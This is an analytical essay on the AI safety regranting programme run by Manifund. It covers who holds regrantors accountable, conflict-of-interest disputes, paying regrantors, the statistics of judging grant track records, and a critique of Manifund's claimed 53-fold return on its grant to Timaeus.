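Regrantors also answer to the platform, the public and the people who ask them for money. These groups differ in how much they see and what they can do about it.

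| Audience | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Donor | Published grants, and whatever the platform reports in private | Choose a regrantor, add to the budget, stop giving |
| Platform | The same, plus the paperwork and any private disclosures | Veto a grant, raise a budget, decide whom to invite back |
| Public | Published grants and write-ups | Comment |
| Applicants | How the regrantor treated them | Ask another regrantor, or comment |

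### What each audience does in practice

The donor has the most power but usually acts late. The anonymous donor behind most of the 2023 round, whom Manifund calls "D", reviewed the grants at the September midpoint, judged them somewhat better than expected and was open to funding another year. When a reader suggested a chat channel where donors could question their regrantors, Manifund guessed that this donor had neither the time nor the interest. People use regranting to avoid such work, but a donor who looks at the grants once or twice a year will find most of the mistakes after the money has been paid out.

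Smaller donors could reward good regrantors by adding to their budgets. Manifund hoped for this in 2023, but about forty individuals gave $95,000 to particular projects that year and very little to regrantors. Joel Becker wrote in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* that he had seen only one person add to regrantors' budgets, and that most of that money went to his own.

Manifund can reject a grant before paying it, but rarely seems to do so on the grant's merits. Its 2023 review describes two refusals, both because the money had run out. Some regrantors with large budgets had left much of their money unspent until the last weeks of the year, then recommended more than Manifund could pay for. Manifund said it would have approved both grants at another time, and apologised to the two grantees.

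Manifund prefers to reward regrantors for good grants. According to its *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*, it raised the budgets of Marcus Abramovitch and Evan Hubinger by $50,000 each in recognition of the grants they had initiated. It plans more such top-ups in 2026. Neither its 2023 review nor its 2026 plans describes cutting a budget because of bad grants, and Manifund says it would gladly have all its past regrantors back, except possibly one called Qualy the Lightbulb. Manifund may have chosen its regrantors well, but it also has few people to check on them. In a funding application, Manifund (2023) described a team of two and said it hoped to hire someone to evaluate grants and assess regrantors. In November 2026, the *AI safety funder bulletin* still put its staff at about two full-time equivalents.

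Even a platform that is willing to withdraw funding may act only after some of the money has been paid. In October 2026, SFF withdrew its recommendation for a researcher because it objected to some of his public statements. He had already received a speculation grant, so SFF could cancel only the rest of the funding.

The public sees almost as much as the donor but can only comment. Regrantors may still care a good deal about what people say. Becker found that regranting made him think harder than his own charitable giving had. He put this down partly to the larger sums but mostly to social pressure, because he felt responsible for whether projects happened and didn't want to look foolish in front of his professional peers. This is one person's account, and Becker took to the job unusually well. Social pressure can also work against the aims of regranting, because a regrantor who fears looking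 foolish may avoid the odd projects that committees already turn down.

Applicants know things that the other audiences don't, such as whether a regrantor answers messages and keeps promises, but they can't do much with that knowledge. Only 14 people made grants in Manifund's 2025 cycle, and an applicant who publicly complains about one of them may worry about putting off the others. In 2023 a reader proposed letting applicants rate regrantors. Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, replied that a review site for charities and funders was one of his pet ideas, but left it for later. Applicants would probably want to write reviews anonymously, which is difficult when a regrantor has dealt with only a dozen people.

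### The 2023 dispute over who gets a budget

Donors have so little control over individual grants that they depend heavily on the choice of regrantor. Manifund (2025) calls this the most important choice that it and its donors face. It looks for people with good taste, time to spare, contacts that other funders lack and no easy access to other money.

In 2023, Manifund's main donor nominated the regrantors with budgets of up to $400,000, and Manifund's own team chose those with $50,000. The team's choices included Chen himself and Rachel Weinberg, who worked full-time on the website and had recently married him.

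Manifund announced the programme on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. An anonymous commenter there thought Weinberg's budget looked suspicious because she was young, had no record as a grantmaker, and had no visible qualification other than the relationship. The commenter asked whether Manifund was giving special privileges to friends, and whether "corrupt" was too strong a word. The commenter also acknowledged having no inside information that suggested malice, and said Weinberg might have excellent judgment.

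Chen replied that he had first hired Weinberg for six weeks, to build a website for a small grants round run by the blogger Scott Alexander. He had consulted Alexander and the charity's board of advisers first. He recognised the potential conflict of interest, but thought she had done the job extremely well. He said that he and Weinberg had budgets mainly to test their own site by making real grants. He invited readers to judge her code and the two grants she had recommended so far.

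The critic found this somewhat reassuring, partly because the board had approved. But Chen had described consulting the board about hiring Weinberg, and giving her a budget was a separate decision.

Weinberg had felt uncomfortable about the idea and initially told Chen she didn't want to do it. She agreed that it looked bad and that nobody would have hired her as a grantmaker elsewhere. She still thought it had been a good decision, because making grants showed her what was wrong with the site. She had already changed the questions on the write-up form and the way the site displayed projects that needed more money. She also argued that her grants were better than leaving the $50,000 in a bank account, where it would otherwise have stayed.

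Her last argument works only if nobody else could have used the money. Manifund was looking for more regrantors at the time, and later that year it had a waiting list of qualified candidates.

Several readers accepted the need for testing but questioned the amount. One suggested that $10,000 would be enough if each test grant were a fifth the size, and didn't see what the quality of Weinberg's code had to do with giving away $50,000. Chen answered that $10,000 covers only a month or two of someone's salary, so it would fund only one grant. Another reader pointed out that applicants would behave differently if they knew the money was trivial or imaginary. Chen's reason justifies giving his staff some real money to spend, but it is a weaker reason for a full budget. Together, he and Weinberg could direct up to $100,000 of the $400,000 that Manifund had set aside for small budgets.

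One commenter, who thought the original criticism too harsh but wasn't fully satisfied by Chen's answer, argued that the anonymous donor was the one with standing to object. Another thought the two had made a mistake in choosing themselves, but decided it was fine if their donors also saw them as grantmakers, but not if the donors would be surprised. This is a sensible test, and Manifund seemed to pass it, since its staff had told their main donor in advance.

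However, Manifund explained in its year-end review that the $50,000 budgets came mostly from its own funds, chiefly a general support grant from SFF. So the anonymous donor who had been told, and to whom some readers deferred, had little money at stake in these budgets. A charity can normally decide how to spend a general support grant, so Manifund probably didn't need SFF's permission, but neither Chen nor Weinberg mentioned what SFF thought.

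Manifund's 2026 wish-list of regrantors includes Weinberg and states that she is married to Chen, which the 2023 announcement did not mention.

### When grantees become regrantors

The former grantees among Manifund's 2025 regrantors include Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, Lisa Thiergart, who came from MIRI, and Tamay Besiroglu, who came from Epoch AI. In 2023, Abramovitch, Hubinger and Tristan Hume together gave Apollo more than $300,000. Abramovitch and Hubinger also funded a $30,000 project by Thiergart and a colleague.

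Of the 34 people on the 2026 wish-list (Manifund, 2026), 15 have been Manifund regrantors before. Another four are founders whose early grants came from regrantors on the same list: Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, Rob Long of Eleos AI, Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk and Joseph Bloom, who now works at the UK's AI Security Institute. Together, these former regrantors and grantees make up more than half the list. The list also includes Linchuan Zhang, a former manager of the Long-Term Future Fund. Manifund praises his early grant to Manifold Markets, Chen's previous venture, and admits that it might be biased.

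Manifund wants people who have made good decisions to be given more money to allocate. It compares regrantors with successful forecasters in a prediction market, whose winnings let them place larger bets, and with founders who sell a start-up and invest in new ones. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) argues that charity lacks this link, so people who spot a good project early gain too little influence from it.

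The comparison with start-ups isn't exact. A founder who sells a company has persuaded a buyer to pay for it and then invests their own money, whereas a successful grantee has usually persuaded other AI safety funders to support their work and then gives away someone else's money. Running an organisation also takes different skills from choosing between other people's proposals. Manifund has better reason to reappoint someone like Becker, whose past grants it can examine, than to assume that a good founder will make a good regrantor.

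Another worry is that people might return favours. A founder may find it awkward to turn down the person who gave them their first grant, and a regrantor may hope that a grantee will later have a budget of their own. There is no obvious example in the 2025 cycle. Manifund lists ten grants by Hobbhahn, mostly for technical research and software, and none of the titles names an organisation run by one of Apollo's three early backers. Besiroglu and Thiergart don't appear as givers.

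A more likely problem, which readers raised in 2023, is that regrantors all know the same people. The wish-list has a category for people with unusual networks, and Manifund says it could use more of them. The category lists one person, a student on leave to work at Constellation, where Weinberg also works.

Open applications can bring in new people, but the funder may already know some of them. In 2023, Manifund invited applications and approved Becker, Ryan Kidd, Renan Araujo and Nuño Sempere. Chen had already taken part in a fellowship programme that Becker ran, so he knew something about how Becker selected people. Becker has since become one of Manifund's most active regrantors. The tie seems to have given Chen useful knowledge, but he would have found it harder to recognise equally good judgment in someone he had never met.

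Manifund's approach therefore probably rewards good judgment but also narrows the group of people who receive budgets. Manifund could limit this by reserving a few budgets in each round for people whom its staff and regrantors have never funded or worked with. Some of these newcomers would choose grants poorly, but at $50,000 each, Manifund could afford to try them.

### Paid regrantors and volunteers

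The FTX Future Fund paid its regrantors for the quality and volume of their grants, and the amount depended partly on whether the fund itself later financed the projects they had started. Manifund's regrantors were volunteers at launch. Chen said his team had gone back and forth on paying them. He thought it was hard to choose between paying by the grant, by the hour or by commission, and suspected that the Future Fund's scheme had created bad incentives and looked bad.

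Paying for volume encourages regrantors to give money away quickly, whether or not they have found good projects. Paying for quality should discourage this, but for the first few months, whoever judges it can mostly see only how promising a grant looks. Rewarding regrantors for projects that the Future Fund later financed brought in a second opinion. But it also gave them a reason to choose projects the fund's staff would like, even though the fund had recruited them to find things it would miss.

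Volunteers have little reason to make any grants, although they also have no financial reason to make bad ones. In 2023, most of Manifund's regrantors with large budgets were busy people who made few grants; Hubinger, who made nine, was the exception. Manifund concluded that even $400,000 was too little to justify much of these regrantors' time. The rush at the end of that year suggests that an expiring budget pressures even unpaid regrantors to spend.

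Becker's experience gives a rough idea of what pay would cost. He listed eight grants worth $51,000 from his first months as a regrantor. He guessed that similar work would have taken him about 59 hours, not counting the extra time he spent because he enjoyed it.

| Arrangement | Total pay | Pay per hour | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | $0 | $0 | Funding what is interesting or close at hand |
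| 2% of grants | $1,020 | $17 | Moving more money |
| 5% of grants | $2,550 | $43 | Moving more money |
| $100 an hour | $5,900 | $100 | Spending longer on each grant |

Hourly pay, at an invented rate, would add almost 12% to the cost of Becker's grants, which is a lot for a small programme. A commission would be cheaper. Lightcone Commons pays its evaluators 2%, and a reader of Manifund's announcement suggested that some regrantors might ask for about 5%. But a commission is a poor fit for regranting, because a regrantor would earn forty times as much from giving $200,000 to an established organisation as from giving $5,000 to a student.

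Volunteers still gain influence and a reputation, and Manifund counts Becker's later job at METR as a benefit of the programme. Relying on volunteers also has drawbacks. A platform will find it awkward to demand detailed reports from someone who is helping for free, and people with secure, well-paid jobs can more easily afford to volunteer.

### AI company employees who fund their own budgets

Manifund plans for AI company employees to pay for part of their own budgets, and it says that many of its best regrantors have worked at such companies. The wish-list's category for these employees has six names, five from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind. Becker, listed elsewhere, has also moved to Anthropic. Manifund has said that it wants regrantors from competing companies, but the list describes nobody as a current employee of OpenAI.

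Manifund's *Find funding, fast* describes the pilot, in which the AI researcher Leo Gao had made ten grants of $10,000 by July 2026, mostly for technical AI safety work. Manifund helped with the logistics. Gao wanted unusual, ambitious ideas that others might hesitate to fund, and was open to anything that interested him.

Nobody can take away the budget of someone who spends their own money, but Manifund still provides some accountability by reviewing each grant and publishing the giver's reasoning. Personal ties still matter, because taxpayers bear some of the cost when donations to Manifund are deducted from taxes in the United States, and other funders may follow the giver's lead.

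Becker had become complacent about his own donations and was more careful once his peers could see his decisions. If other regrantors are like him, publishing their write-ups matters at least as much when they give their own money as when they give someone else's.

Employees of AI companies also have a conflict of interest regardless of whose money they spend. They may own shares in their employer, and some AI safety groups test that company's models or campaign for laws to restrain it. When Hume, who works at Anthropic, helped to fund Apollo in 2023, he wrote that its founders' published work had contributed significantly to Anthropic's research. Apollo later tested models for Anthropic before their release. Hume could judge Apollo's research better than most outsiders, but his employer also had an interest in it.

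Other funders are stricter about money from the industry. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, the Astralis Foundation accepts no donations from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) invests in some AI companies but by default donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the policies its grantees work on. As a middle course, Manifund could accept employees' money but ask someone else to decide on grants to groups that test or lobby about their employer.

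Pooling an employee's money with other donors' money creates a further problem. If the employee supplies a share s of the budget and every grant draws on both sources in proportion, a grant of G dollars costs the employee

own cost = s × G

Suppose the employee puts in $50,000 and the other donors together put in another $50,000, so that s is one half. A $20,000 grant to a friend then costs the employee $10,000. An employee who thought the friend's project was worth $12,000 would refuse to pay for all of it but would pay half. The contribution still gives donors some reassurance, since few people would pay half the cost of a project they thought worthless, but the reassurance weakens as the employee's share shrinks.

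It would help to keep the two sums separate, so that the employee could use their own money for friends, former students and projects related to their employer, and the donors' money for everything else. This wouldn't fully remove the conflict, because when donors pay for a stranger's project that the employee would have funded anyway, the employee has more money left for a friend's. But donors would at least know which grants they had paid for.

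Regrantors can also use Manifund to invest in companies or lend to them. JueYan Zhang, who runs a separate AI safety fund, has used it to invest $400,000 in one company and lend $400,000 to another organisation. Manifund generally returns any proceeds to the regrantor's account on the site, and the regrantor can then give them away again. Even if other donors supplied half the money for an investment, the regrantor would control all the gains unless the regrantor and donors had agreed otherwise at the start.

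## Why a regrantor's track record is hard to read

In November 2025, Thomas Larsen gave $40,000 to a researcher's project on how to build world-models (computers' internal pictures of how the world works) that are powerful but also safe and easy for people to inspect. Larsen wrote that his median expectation was that the project "doesn't end up mattering", because the problem was so hard. He funded it anyway because it was fairly cheap, few people were trying anything similar, and success would matter a great deal. He also guessed that most other grantmakers would find it hard to assess and would pass it over.

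If the project fails, donors will learn almost nothing about Larsen's judgment, because he expected it to fail.

### Good decisions that turn out badly

A grant of this kind is worth making if

chance of success × value of success > cost

Suppose the project has a 2% chance of working. The $40,000 is then well spent if success would be worth more than $2m to the donor, even though 98 out of 100 such grants would fail. Now suppose a critic thinks Larsen is too hopeful and puts the chance at 0.2%, which makes failure 99.8% likely instead of 98%. If a donor starts out 50% confident in each view, seeing the project fail should raise their confidence in the critic to about 50.5%. Success would be much better evidence, because it is ten times as likely if Larsen is right, but neither Larsen nor the critic expects it.

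The donor may also have to wait years for a result. In *Research Agenda*, the researcher quotes an earlier, "semi-arbitrary" deadline of 2030 for a robust solution to alignment. A progress report on Manifund divides the work into five steps, from mathematically defining a well-structured world-model to writing the code. The researcher described the first step as arguably the hardest and reported very promising progress. The report includes no one else's assessment, and few people could give one.

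Other research is useful only in certain futures. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Ryan Kidd wrote that PIBBSS mainly supports basic research. He thought that some of it would probably lead nowhere but could prove vital in bad scenarios, such as one where AI rapidly improves itself. If those scenarios never happen, his $25,000 grant will look wasted, even if it was a sensible precaution.

Even success can be hard to interpret. Larsen also gave a total of $40,000 to a team studying acausal interactions, which concern how AI systems might coordinate with other agents they can't communicate with. He thought the team might well make no progress, and called the value of any progress "sign uncertain", meaning it could do more harm than good. If the team published an excellent paper, most reviewers would count the grant as a success, but Larsen wouldn't be sure.

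### Luck and skill over twenty grants

Looking at many grants at once helps, because luck tends to even out. But it evens out slowly when most of a portfolio's value comes from a few grants, known as hits. Suppose that 5% of an ordinary regrantor's grants are hits, and 10% of a good regrantor's. After 20 grants each, their records would look like this:

| Hits in 20 grants | Ordinary regrantor | Good regrantor |
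|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 12% |
| One | 38% | 27% |
| Two or more | 26% | 61% |

If each grant has a 5% chance of success for an ordinary regrantor and a 10% chance for a good one, about one in eight good regrantors would have no successes after 20 grants. About a quarter of ordinary regrantors would have at least two successes to cite in a fundraising appeal.

How many grants would it take to tell them apart? A common standard in research is to accept a 5% chance of calling an ordinary regrantor good, and to require an 80% chance (the "power" of the test) of recognising a good one. If p₀ is the ordinary hit rate and p₁ the good one, the usual approximation for the number of grants is

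n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

With rates of 5% and 10%, this gives about 150 grants. The 22 regrantors in Manifund's programme have made 331 grants, or about 15 each, but the number varies widely. Manifund's list for the 2025 cycle shows 38 grants by Kidd and five by Larsen. Kidd made his 38 in 15 months and would reach 150 in about five years at that pace. But eight of them paid for conference travel or posters, and a $502 travel grant is less likely to become a hit than $100,000 for a new organisation.

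The calculation assumes that each regrantor's hit rate stays the same, that grants succeed or fail independently, and that everyone can recognise a hit. All three assumptions are optimistic. If a regrantor backs five projects built on the same theory, they may all fail together, so five grants can provide little more evidence than one. Reviewers will also make mistakes. If they miss a third of the real hits and wrongly count 5% of the other grants as hits, the number of grants needed rises from 150 to more than 500, which is more than Manifund's whole programme has made.

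A larger difference in skill is much easier to detect. If an outstanding regrantor hits on 20% of grants, about 25 grants are enough to distinguish them from an ordinary one. Nobody knows the real hit rates, so some regrantors may be this good, and their records may already show it.

A donor can also decide who gets next year's budget without a researcher's standard of proof. If half of all regrantors are good, a person with two or more hits in 20 grants has a 70% chance of being one of them. If only a quarter are good, the chance is 43%. Giving that person more money is therefore reasonable and fits Manifund's policy of rewarding people who have made good calls. But the best record in a group isn't proof of skill, because even if all 22 regrantors were ordinary and had made 20 grants each, there would be an 82% chance that at least one had three or more hits.

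### A 53-fold return on Timaeus

Manifund's favourite success is the $143,000 that four of its regrantors gave in 2023 to the team that became Timaeus. Evan Hubinger, who had mentored its founder, Jesse Hoogland, gave the most. Timaeus launched that October and named the Manifund grant as its funding. SFF gave it $455,000 later that autumn, and Coefficient Giving gave it $2m and $1.5m in 2025.

In June 2026, Timaeus announced that it was merging into a new non-profit called Resolution, together with researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Resolution wants to find stronger reasons for confidence that very advanced AI will be safe, by combining mathematical theory with experiments and having AI systems do much of the work. Coefficient Giving gave Resolution $160m, its largest AI safety grant so far.

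Manifund then asked what the regrantors' money would be worth if Timaeus had been a start-up and its early donors had owned shares. It worked out the answer as follows:

1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including the $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors.
2. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. But its leader, Geoffrey Irving, came from AISI and may deserve much of the credit, so Manifund credited Timaeus with only 20% of the $160m, or $32m.
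3. $32m is about 53 times $599,700.
4. Multiplying $143,000 by 53 gives $7.6m, which is more than the $5.2m that Manifund had budgeted for regranting since the programme began.

Manifund states two assumptions. It treats all donations in a year as one funding round, and it supposes that Timaeus sells the same share of its "impact equity" every year. The second assumption explains why the calculation can compare sums of money raised instead of the value of the organisation. If investors pay R dollars for a share e of a company, they value the whole company at R/e. When e is the same in both years, it cancels out:

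growth in value = ($32,000,000 / e) ÷ ($599,700 / e) ≈ 53

However, each time a start-up sells new shares, its earlier investors' stakes shrink. If Timaeus had sold a fifth of itself in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the 2023 donors would have kept 0.8³, or 51%, of their original share. Manifund's stake would then be worth $3.9m, which is less than the regranting budget.

The calculation also includes the full Resolution grant, but only $108m of it is unconditional, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The other $52m depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. If Manifund had used only the $108m, its stake would have been worth about $5.15m, just short of the budget.

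| Version of the calculation | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|
| As published, with 20% of $160m | $7.6m |
| Half of $160m, to match the founding team | $19.1m |
| 10% of $160m | $3.8m |
| 20% of the unconditional $108m | $5.15m |
| 20% of $160m, with a fifth of Timaeus sold each later year | $3.9m |
| Stopping in 2025, with $3.5m from Coefficient Giving | $0.8m |

The grant looks very good in every row, because even the lowest figure is nearly six times the original sum. But the claim that it paid for the whole programme holds only if we credit at least 14% of Resolution to Timaeus, and any figure for that share is a guess.

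By this method, the grant had grown about sixfold by the end of 2025 and 53-fold by the following summer. The research can hardly have become nine times as valuable in a few months. The return grew partly because the funder had much more money to give. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168m in 2024 to $351m in 2025, and that it expected to pass $1bn in 2026, roughly a sixfold increase in two years. Dividing the 53-fold return by six leaves about nine, which would make the stake worth $1.3m. Early grants to many AI safety groups would have benefited from the same increase in funding, whoever chose them.

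### What follow-on funding measures

Follow-on funding is an ambiguous measure of a grant's success. It could mean that the research is valuable, that other funders agreed with the regrantor, or that the regrantor helped raise the money, and a donor would judge the regrantor differently in each case. The measure is appealing because it is in dollars and is available long before anyone knows whether the research has made AI safer.

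A regrantor's track record is a weak measure of the research they fund. In its 2023 Manifund proposal, the Timaeus team promised to find out within six months whether developmental interpretability was viable. In particular, it wanted to know how far phase transitions, or abrupt changes during training, explain the structure inside a neural network. When it launched, Timaeus said the strongest criticism it knew of was that nobody yet knew how common these transitions were, or whether they were a good target for alignment research.

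The team later judged that the first project had succeeded. Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, a second funding request, reports that the team confirmed phase transitions in simple models. Larger models changed less sharply but still went through hidden stages, which the team could detect using the local learning coefficient, a rough measure of how far one can disturb a model's internal numbers before its behaviour changes. Richardson, reviewing the grant for Manifund, wrote that the existence and significance of phase transitions seemed to have been validated. The team's own summary is more qualified, because the original idea needed some changes to work in realistic models.

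The second project had patchier results. Timaeus asked for $670,000 to apply its methods to practical safety problems and received $80,680. In August 2026, Hoogland reported on the four planned studies. The team never started one, on a way of tricking models with very long prompts. It did not build its planned detector for hidden backdoors in models, although someone else had succeeded with a similar project. It left the third study unpublished after other researchers independently took up some of its main ideas, though some of the rest went into a later paper. The fourth led to a position paper and further research. The report is honest, and a team that got 12% of the money it asked for can't be blamed for doing less than it planned. But the project's early backers earned a 53-fold return, which someone reading only about the research would not guess.

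The $160m also pays for future work, and Resolution describes its research directions as bets "all of which could fail". The money is a cost of the research rather than a result, so if two groups could solve the same problem and one needed ten times as much computing, Manifund's method would rate that group's early donors ten times as highly.

Follow-on funding is better evidence of agreement among funders, provided that they judged the research themselves. Some donors say they didn't. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, supported Timaeus's second project because he was impressed by how well the team worked. He said he had not had time to evaluate the research in depth and did not want others to defer to him on it. He was somewhat sceptical of this type of theory, having seen other elegant mathematical approximations explain little about real networks. He also disclosed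 that he advised Timaeus informally and that Hoogland worked from FAR.AI's office space. His support counts as follow-on funding, but it is stronger evidence about the team than about developmental interpretability.

It is also unclear how much one can infer about Timaeus from Coefficient Giving's decision. Coefficient Giving announced the $160m as support for "a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving" without mentioning Timaeus. It may still have thought highly of the Timaeus researchers, who make up about half of the founding team.

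Finally, a regrantor can help a project raise later funding. Manifund thinks that public comments by Hubinger and Kidd probably helped Timaeus raise more from SFF, and Hoogland agrees. This help is useful to a good project, but it makes follow-on funding a circular test of the regrantor's judgment, because a persuasive write-up or a famous name can attract the money that then makes the original grant look like a good choice.

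A reader of Manifund's post suggested going further and repaying small, fast funders out of any later grant from a large one. The reader hoped small funders would then back a project "especially" if they expected Coefficient Giving to fund it anyway. That could make sense if small funders are faster and can put the returned money to better use. But it would reward regrantors for predicting what a large funder will like, when they are supposed to find projects that large funders miss.

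### What the first grant changed

The counterfactual effect of a grant is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe that alternative for Timaeus, but there are some clues. Before the regrants, the team had sent broader applications to SFF and to Lightspeed, another funding programme. Richardson thought it "probable", though not guaranteed, that Timaeus would have received its later funding regardless. Hoogland says the grant let the team start months earlier, but he doesn't say they would have given up without it.

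In Richardson's review, Austin Chen recalled a "regrantor game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo Research, in which all the regrantors thought both groups were well worth funding but nobody knew whose budget the money should come from. If he is right, somebody would probably have funded them eventually. Funding Timaeus would then be weak evidence of unusual taste, since the regrantors who held back had spotted it too, and those who paid would deserve credit mainly for acting.

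Manifund concludes that helping a safety project start three months sooner is "really valuable", citing *AI 2040*, a forecast in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research. But a head start in 2023 matters at that moment only if it lasts until then. Resolution's launch seems to have depended partly on AI progress that would have happened on the same date whenever Timaeus began. Its founders argued that the time was right because AI systems had recently become able to make useful progress in theoretical research. But they also say that their experience of working together across Timaeus and AISI was one reason for the merger, and they would have had less of it if Timaeus had started later.

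Thinking about counterfactuals doesn't necessarily make the grant look worse than Manifund's figure. Let d be the amount by which the regrants raised the chance that Timaeus would bring $32m worth of Resolution into being. Then

counterfactual effect = d × $32m

This exceeds the $5.2m regranting budget if d is more than about 16%. Someone who thinks Timaeus had a one-in-four chance of falling apart without the regrants could therefore defend an estimate of $8m, which is even larger than Manifund's. Someone who thinks SFF would almost certainly have rescued it would put the effect close to zero, apart from the months gained. Both positions fit what Richardson and Hoogland wrote.

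The formula can count the same effect more than once when several funders are involved. If Timaeus needed both the regrants and SFF's money to survive, the formula credits each with the full $32m, for a total of $64m. Manifund avoids this by dividing the credit in proportion to how much each funder gave in 2023, but this method doesn't account for who gave first or who would have given anyway.

In its list of people it would like as regrantors, Manifund mentions Timaeus when describing Hubinger, Kidd, Marcus Abramovitch and Rachel Weinberg. All four did fund Timaeus, but someone comparing their records would count one success four times. Kidd and Weinberg funded it after Hubinger did, and partly because of him. Kidd may have shown good judgment in trusting Hubinger, but that is a different skill from finding the project.

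None of these calculations subtracts any harm, and a return measured in dollars raised can never fall below zero. The team warned in its 2023 proposal that developmental interpretability could accidentally help people build more capable AI. It thought this risk was quite low for the first year but was less confident about later years, and it planned a confidential assessment. Resolution has said it may also do harm by hiring experienced researchers away from new organisations that need founders. It also worries that it could reduce opportunities for junior researchers, because it doesn't plan to hire people who need much mentoring.

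### How Manifund reviews its own grants

Manifund has published more about its results than most funders of its size. Its two main reviews, from 2025 and 2026, were also appeals to donors, so they are likely to emphasise successes.

The 2025 review is more useful for judging decisions, because Richardson chose three grants he liked and three he thought were poor fits for regranting, and explained why. Besides Timaeus, he liked the grants to the newsletter ChinaTalk and to Gavin Leech's 2024 survey of AI safety research. Regrantors Neel Nanda and Kidd gave Leech $9,000, enough for a basic version. Open Philanthropy then added $5,000 and other donors $12,000. The survey came out as planned but got about half as many upvotes on LessWrong as the previous year's, and Leech didn't produce the glossy version for policymakers. Richardson said he would still have supported the grant even if he had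 known this in advance. Nanda was less sure that it was a particularly good grant.

Success stories can also become simpler as people retell them. In 2026, Manifund wrote that the survey began with $8,000 from Nanda and that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) went on to "fund the rest". By Richardson's figures, Coefficient Giving provided less than a fifth of the total.

The three poor fits were $200,000 for a confidential benchmark at Epoch AI, $250,000 from Dan Hendrycks to his own organisation's AI Frontiers (he disputed its inclusion), and $100,000 from Gleave to SaferAI, which works on AI risk management. Richardson worried that SaferAI's leaders were inexperienced and might be expanding too fast to use more money well. Gleave defended the grant, saying that SaferAI was one of very few policy groups to have gained any traction in the European Union and the only one he could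 think of in France. SaferAI also couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money, which left it with few other sources of funding.

Richardson made that criticism only a few months after the grant, so it concerned the decision rather than the result. Most of his complaints about Epoch also concerned the decision. Coefficient Giving has since recommended a further $68m for Epoch over three years. By the reasoning behind the 53-fold claim, the Epoch regrant might now look like one of the programme's great successes. Richardson's objection would still stand, because Epoch already had plenty of money from other funders and would very likely have grown without the regrant.

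Manifund deserves credit for publishing these criticisms while asking donors for money. It named large grants by prominent regrantors, printed two regrantors' replies, and acknowledged that a grant could be a poor fit for the programme but still a good use of money. Chen also listed warning signs, including large grants from a single busy regrantor to an organisation that already had money, and explained why each could be misleading.

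The 2026 appeal has no list of poor fits. Manifund argues that a few successes are enough to "prove the value" of its programme, since giving is "hits-based". If a few grants produce most of the value, a reviewer does have to look closely at them, and counting failures would be unfair. But a few successes can't show that the regrantors were better than anyone else. Manifund's regrantors have backed 201 projects. At the ordinary 5% hit rate from the earlier example, they would have had about ten hits, more than enough to fill the appeal's list of successes.

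The successes on the list also differ in what they show.

| Project | Regrants | What happened later | Main difficulty in giving credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | $190,000 | Became a standard test of hazardous knowledge in AI models | Unclear how much safer it has made them |
| Neuronpedia | $2,500 | AI companies use its tools | It changed its plan after the grant |
| ChinaTalk | About $37,000 | Grew to five full-time staff | Interest in Chinese AI was rising |
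| Apollo Research | $335,000 | Tests models for leading companies | It already had $2m |

WMDP is strong evidence in one respect, because other researchers chose to use it. Manifund describes WMDP, a set of 3,600 questions, as the standard benchmark for researchers who try to make models forget hazardous knowledge. This use is closer to the grant's purpose than a later donation would be. But it doesn't show whether any released model is less dangerous as a result, which would be much harder to find out.

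Neuronpedia was a plan for a game when it received its $2,500, and only later became a set of research tools. Chen and Abramovitch may have seen that its founder could make something good, but they can't have been judging the tools that people now admire. Counting their successful grants would give them the same credit whether or not they saw that potential.

The ChinaTalk regrants are the best evidence for a large counterfactual effect. ChinaTalk had two part-time staff and ran on $35,000 a year. The regrants from Joel Becker and Hubinger were its first outside funding, exceeded its annual budget, and let its founder, Jordan Schneider, spend less time on paid consulting. By early 2025 its newsletter had grown from 26,000 subscribers to 51,000, and Richardson was impressed that it had covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek well before most Western media. Some of that growth probably came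 from DeepSeek's sudden fame, but ChinaTalk could benefit from that fame only because it was already covering the subject.

Manifund says the Apollo grants are less exciting than some of the others because Apollo had already raised $2m. It still estimates a return of about ten times, based on its guess that Apollo's company raised roughly $20m from investors in 2026. Investors usually hope to make a profit, so their money measures something different from a charitable grant to Resolution.

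Grantees' reports fill in some of the gaps. Rob Long called his $7,200 from Becker "absolutely clutch", and only he could know how close he was to spending those five weeks on job applications. But people seldom publicly criticize someone who gave them money. Hoogland's report on the second Timaeus project is more informative than most praise because he reviewed the original plans and identified those the team had dropped.

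Manifund also asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to review all the regrants and rank the best in hindsight. Manifund's staff thought Claude did "a pretty good job" and put its first five choices and its eighth on their list of hits. They don't explain in the appeal why they left out the sixth and seventh. The ranking covers many more grants than a busy employee would probably review, but Claude can't observe what would have happened without each grant. If it relied mainly on public information, it would also tend to favour grantees who later became well known. The staff's approval shows that the ranking matched their opinions, which is weaker evidence than if it had matched those of an outside expert who hadn't seen their favourites.

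Both the staff and Claude were looking for the best grants, so their results provide little evidence about the typical one. Since Manifund publishes every regrant, an outsider could draw 30 at random from the early years and ask each grantee what they did, who else would have paid and what went wrong. The answers would be better evidence about the programme than six successes chosen for an appeal, although 30 grants would be too few to rank the regrantors.

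## Judging regrantors before the research has paid off

Donors will have to decide several times whether to renew or drop a regrantor before they can tell whether the research was worth funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) avoids this wait by having other people judge its speculators' grants within months and changing each speculator's budget to match.

### How impact futures work

The Survival and Flourishing Fund explains its rule with an imaginary speculator called Alice, who starts with a budget of $200,000.

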